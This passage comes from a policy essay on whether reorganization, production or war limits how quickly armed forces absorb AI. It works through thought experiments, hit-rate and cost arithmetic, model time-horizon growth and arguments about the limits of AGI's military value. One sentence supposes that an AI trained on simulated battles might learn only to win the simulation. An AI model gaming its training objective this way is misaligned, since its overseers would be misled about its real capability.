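Cheap long-range drones show why a force may have to change how it fights. Horowitz compares Iran's Shahed drone with an American cruise missile that costs about $3 million. The Shahed is less sophisticated, but a force can fire it in large salvos that wear down air defenses and clear a path for better missiles. Armed forces used to sending one excellent missile at each target would have to plan, stockpile and command differently to get much from the Shahed.

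Some tools, however, bring large gains without any such change. Guidance software on Ukrainian drones leaves the crew's job much the same. Joshi reports that without the software, average pilots hit their targets perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time and highly trained ones up to 75 percent. Joshi cites the systems' developers for a rate above 80 percent with the software. They have an incentive to overstate it, but even half the improvement would be large for average pilots.

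Defenders of the premise can reply that Ukraine had already created drone units, schools and supply lines, and that the same software would do little for an army without them. That is true, but it also means that a force that has reorganized can benefit from later tools almost at once. Nobody has measured how much of AI's military value depends on reorganization, so the "most" in the premise is a judgment.

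### A perfect staff officer and unlimited drones

Two thought experiments help separate the value of better thinking from the value of more equipment. In the first, an armed force receives an AI staff officer that reasons without error, and nothing else about the force changes. The force can run as many copies as it likes on its secure networks. The AI can advise and draft but cannot give orders, and it has access only to the force's data.

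After a day, the headquarters has better plans, faster translations and fewer errors in its supply tables. The officers don't know that the AI is perfect, so they still check its work. Their weapons and their rules for approving strikes haven't changed.

After a year, the headquarters staff have seen the AI proved right many times and check its work less. It has also helped them find missing data and write new courses. By then the headquarters can probably prepare targets faster than the force can hit them, and better planning cannot make up for a lack of missiles. Joshi quotes a 2023 warning in the *British Army Review* that an enemy might produce more waves of troops than Britain had the sensors or long-range weapons to deal with.

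In the second experiment, the same force receives unlimited drones with batteries and spare parts, and suppliers replace them whenever designs change. Suppose it has 200 trained pilots who can each fly ten drones a day. On the first day it flies 2,000 drones and leaves the rest in storage. If its school can train 100 pilots every three months, roughly the time Ukrainian pilots need to become minimally effective, then after a year, without losses, it has:

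200 + (4 × 100) = 600 pilots, who can fly 6,000 drones a day

By then the force's drones also interfere with one another's radio signals and share the sky with helicopters and artillery shells. Human controllers now keep such traffic apart by assigning routes and times, a method Steckler considers unsuitable for airspace full of drones.

| | Perfect AI staff officer | Unlimited drones |
|---|---|---|
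| After a day | Better drafts, which officers still check | Existing crews fly as many as they can |
| After a year | Much faster planning; weapons and approvals limit the effect | Three times as many crews; coordination limits the effect |
| After five years without reorganization | Excellent paperwork for the old way of fighting | A huge stock that mostly supports older weapons |
| After five years with reorganization | A smaller headquarters and different spending priorities | Units that can coordinate attacks by thousands of drones |

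Both gifts help on the first day, which suggests that technology has some value before an organization changes. How much difference they make after five years depends mostly on reorganization. But the force with the perfect planner would also gain from more weapons, and the force with unlimited drones would gain from better planning software, so organization is not the only limit even here. These thought experiments cannot show how long any of this would take.

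### Premise 3: the change takes longer than making the equipment

LUCAS drones were in combat less than a year after the contract, while the US Army took six years just to replace its 1976 manual. Comparisons like this make it seem obvious that absorption is the binding delay. According to Joshi, the Royal Air Force does not expect autonomous fighters to be viable before 2040, which also supports this view. Horowitz suspects that armed forces underestimate how quickly AI will improve, but thinks bureaucracy and budgets could still delay such aircraft until 2040, even if the AI were ready and factories could build them.

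Major weapons often take longer to develop than to absorb. The US programs that have delivered took 11 years on average, much of it for design and construction, while the Army took about nine years to get from the 1973 Arab-Israeli war to the AirLand Battle manual.

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, argues in a Modern War Institute article that AI will make physical production more of a limit on new weapons. A new weapon starts with an observation in battle, which suggests an idea. Researchers then confirm the science, engineers design a prototype, testers test it and factories produce it. Skilled human thinking is now the scarcest input at every step. If AI made it abundant, the scarce inputs would be laboratories, test ranges, production lines and the networks that bring back data from the battlefield. An AI could design a missile quickly, but the manufacturer would still have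 to find materials, rebuild its assembly line and hire skilled workers, and robots are still clumsy at much of this work.

Lavelle therefore wants the United States to build flexible factories now and keep them busy by buying cheaper weapons with short lives. Horowitz similarly says that the existing plants that make the most advanced anti-ship missiles could not expand quickly, even if Congress fully funded the missiles.

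Lavelle is persuasive about production but says little about what happens after delivery. Lavelle's cycle ends with deployment and has no separate stage for doctrine, organization or training, which Replicator also neglected. More capable AI would help officers write doctrine, but crews would still need time to practice it.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that by the mid-2030s AI could also cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware by a factor of ten, even without better robots. The argument depends on how much of the cost is office work. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending. Finance, legal work, sales and similar functions account for another 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to producing and launching rockets,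 which includes physical work, office work and materials.

Those figures do not get as far as a factor of ten. If AI did all the research, development and administration for nothing, the companies would still pay the remaining share:

1 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.0 and 1 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 3.2

Costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a factor of ten, the companies would also have to cut their production costs by 68 to 80 percent. Pimpale expects components to become much cheaper too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, and that expense is spread over few units. Pimpale also expects larger savings on defense products because they involve more paperwork. A factor of ten is possible, but the two companies' accounts do not establish it.

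Lower costs do not guarantee earlier delivery, because a cheap component still has to pass its tests and a battery factory still takes time to build. But if Pimpale is even partly right, a country could afford to build more factories at once, which would shorten the hardware delay and leave absorption as the binding one in more cases. For now, the premise is true of software that runs on existing machines and of small batches of simple drones. It is false of many major weapons and doubtful for American drones in the hundreds of thousands, which need parts that the United States cannot yet make in quantity.

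### Premise 4: whether war would shorten the change

War has sometimes made governments move very fast. Within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States created the War Production Board and gave it sweeping power over industry. Steckler groups the obstacles to military AI into eight barriers and expects a total war with a country like China to lower most of them, but not all:

| Barrier | Expected effect of total war | What would remain |
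|---|---|---|
| Political obstacles | Among the first to fall | Partisan disputes, if the war drags on |
| Bureaucratic processes | Much faster | Little that Steckler names |
| Cultural inertia | Gives way once the consequences are clear | Attachment to familiar methods early in the war |
| Technical problems | More money and better engineers | The hardest problems |
| Testing | Faster, as in Ukraine | A minimum standard of safety and reliability |
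| Industrial challenges | Higher production | High wages; shortages of rare earths, batteries and older chips |
| Integration | More urgency | The difficulty of using new systems on a large scale |
| Oversight | Some faster procedures | Commanders' authority over the use of force |

Politics, bureaucracy and culture account for much of absorption time, and Steckler expects war to lower these barriers most. That counts against the premise that absorption is the binding delay. Some of the worst remaining problems concern hardware, so in a long total war a shortage of batteries or chips could become the binding delay for drones instead.

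Steckler's historical examples are less encouraging about speed. The United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War, but still rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete. It lost more B-29s to engine problems than to enemy fire. In Iraq, troops urgently requested vehicles that could withstand mines and roadside bombs. The vehicles took years to arrive, and Steckler attributes the deaths of hundreds of soldiers and marines to the delay.

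The B-29 shows the problems haste can cause, while the slow response in Iraq came in a war that did not threaten the survival of the United States. Ukraine, whose survival was at stake, changed much faster. The premise therefore fits a limited war, or one that ends within months, better than a long fight for survival. Steckler's larger concern is that a force may lose before it has time to adapt.

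### Whether AI can speed up its own absorption

AI can already do some of the paperwork that makes absorption slow. It can turn battlefield reports into a draft requirement, suggest test cases or rewrite a manual after an exercise. Pentagon officials are proud of using it for reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

Developers can train models most easily on tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Training is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm. Military doctrine has both problems, because a manual is only really tested in war. An AI could play thousands of simulated battles, but it might only learn to win the simulation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's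 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That task concerned AI research rather than weapons, and later models may do better.

Even excellent drafts have to wait for people:

| Step | What AI could do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Draft and compare options | Choose what the force will give up |
| Budget | Prepare figures and briefings | Vote on the money |
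| Security approval | Check code and collect evidence | Accept the remaining risk |
| Field test | Design trials and analyze the results | Operate the system as ordinary users |
| Doctrine and training | Draft manuals and play the enemy | Approve the manual and practice it |
| Use of force | Suggest a target | Decide whether to strike |

Horowitz, who helped drive Replicator, says the Pentagon had to brief Congress over 40 times to move 0.05 percent of the defense budget to the program. AI could have written the briefings, but members of Congress would still have wanted to question the officials responsible. Horowitz complains that in the US system "fourteen different people can say no" to a capability while no single person can approve it.

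An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose absorption takes 24 months, of which ten go into drafting and analysis and 14 into decisions, field tests and practice. If AI made the drafting and analysis ten times as fast, absorption would take:

1 + 14 = 15 months

That is a large saving, but even instant drafting would leave 14 months. To save more time, the force would have to require fewer people to approve each step, shorten its tests or hand some decisions to software. It could do all of these, but it might then miss faults that the old process would have caught.

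AI can also reduce how much people have to learn, which challenges the premise more than faster paperwork does. Joshi says that Ukrainian soldiers can reach the high hit rates of guided drones with about 30 minutes of training. If that is right, software can replace much of a skill that otherwise takes months to learn. The figure probably covers only the final attack, since a crew still has to choose a target, avoid friendly jammers and get the drone close. Officers in a headquarters have no similar shortcut yet for learning when to trust a model and when to overrule it.

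### Models that become outdated during absorption

While a force absorbs one model, companies release better ones. METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a force chooses a model and then takes 24 months to absorb it:

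24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings

2^6.7 ≈ 100

On that trend, the newest models would be able to complete tasks about 100 times as long as the force's model could. The table applies the same calculation to shorter delays:

| Time from choosing a model to using it | Doublings | Growth in the length of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month, about the Pentagon's target | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| 7 months, as in the move off Claude | 1.9 | 3.8 times |
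| 15 months, as when Claude joined Maven | 4.2 | 18 times |
| 24 months | 6.7 | 100 times |

Short delays add up at this rate. ChatGPT reached the Pentagon's portal nearly two months after its planned July launch, a delay of about half a doubling time.

The doubling time describes the recent past fairly reliably. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A 10 percent error would change the factor of 100 to as little as 67 or as much as 170. The time horizons themselves are less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3. Naam's objection is more serious for military planners, because the tasks that AI could complete in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between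 June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

A force can avoid most of the problem if it can change a weapon's AI model without replacing the rest of the weapon. Horowitz describes a weapon as a "truck" that travels to the target, a "brain" that guides it, and a sensor or warhead. A force should be able to put a new brain into an old truck, which requires common technical standards and government ownership of more of the designs. Otherwise it has to buy both from the same company.

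In Ukraine, the German company Helsing adapts its software to airframes from different producers. It also builds its own drones in southern Germany for NATO countries. These drones cost more, but Helsing builds them because it is easier to match software to hardware that it controls.

Retraining people is harder than updating software. Officers who have learned where one model makes mistakes may look for the same mistakes in its successor and miss new ones. But a force gains little by replacing a model every few months if the old one already finds supply errors well enough. A model's age matters more in a contest such as cyberattack, where the opponent may have a newer one.

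### Premise 5: whether armed forces can bypass the change

A government might create a new force instead of reforming its existing ones. The Autonomous Warfare Command could write doctrine and train drone crews without first persuading every infantry and fighter commander. But it would still have to find people and bases, and commanders elsewhere would have to learn to work with it. A new command can shorten the delay by concentrating authority, but training and practice would still be necessary.

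An armed force could also buy a service instead of a tool. A company could operate surveillance drones or analyze satellite images with its own staff and sell the results, so the force would have fewer specialists to recruit and less software to maintain. This could work well for mapping, maintenance or intelligence, where the force already knows what to do with the results. It is less suitable for attacks, because officers still have to take responsibility for each use of force. It also increases the dependence on suppliers that the Pentagon discovered in its dispute with Anthropic. A contractor may withdraw when the fighting gets dangerous, leaving the force without the skills it needs.

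Small elite units can move much faster than the rest of a force. The US Army's 25th Infantry Division has a 13-person "Lightning Lab" that builds and tests its own drones. Steckler considers it promising but doubts that its success will matter unless the wider Army learns from it. Admiral Tony Radakin, then head of Britain's armed forces, described the same difficulty. Britain had helped Ukraine quickly under special rules that favored speed and accepted risk. Elsewhere, in remarks quoted by Joshi, he saw only "pockets of innovation rather than the wholesale transformation we need". He proposed keeping strict rules for projects such as nuclear weapons and running more of the others under rules that made it "safe to fail".

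The premise is weak where a few people can support a whole force, as in cyberattack, long-range strikes and targeting with Maven. It is much stronger when thousands of separate units need the capability, such as drone defenses for every infantry company. Supporters can reply that an elite unit is not usable military power, which requires ordinary units to use a capability repeatedly. But that definition should not decide the matter, because a specialized unit that fired enough long-range drones could stop an invasion even if ordinary battalions could not do the same.

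### Limited gains even after absorption

The political scientist Alex Weisiger argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that even an armed force that had successfully incorporated AGI would make limited gains against a capable opponent. This is a separate claim about the size of the gains from AI rather than their timing.

Part of the argument concerns intelligence. Competent opponents avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist will sometimes lose. In a simple example, an attacker can go north or south and the defender can block only one route. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker's chance of getting through is the same on either route:

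0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 percent

Better reasoning does not improve those odds, although better sensors might, by revealing where the defender has gone. Weisiger's example is Germany's attack on France in 1940, which succeeded, but if the Allies had recognized the plan sooner, they might have cut off and surrounded the German army. AGI might have identified the attack as Germany's best option, but it would still have been a gamble. AGI could also find the way through well-prepared defenses that would lose the fewest lives and vehicles, but the attacker would still lose many of both.

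In Ukraine, both sides responded to drones by investing in jammers and nets, and Weisiger expects any weapon that gives one side a large advantage to become the other side's main target. A force that relied on such a weapon would then lose equipment constantly and could fight only as fast as it could replace what it lost. Hardware could therefore limit the effect of AI even where absorption had determined when it arrived.

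Weisiger accepts that AGI would widen the gap between advanced forces and those unprepared for modern war, and could make well-supplied defenses even harder to attack. A limited gain can also decide a close war. But victory in battle does not guarantee the political result a government wants. Weisiger points out that the United States had more than enough military power in Iraq and Afghanistan and still could not impose its preferred form of government.

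Weisiger also thinks that nuclear weapons would continue to protect the countries that have them, because the weapons are easier to hide than to find. Pimpale disagrees, and argues that a disarming attack has always been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could make it affordable. The attacker could use large numbers of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space to stop any surviving missiles.

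Weisiger's position is safer for the near future. Pimpale's plan needs several enormous construction projects to all succeed, and according to Pimpale, the first satellite in the planned US radar constellation will not launch until 2028. Rivals could watch the satellites and interceptors go up and would have years to respond by building more missiles or hiding them better. But if AI lowered the leader's costs much more than its rivals' costs, the rivals would spend more on each response than the leader would spend to defeat it.
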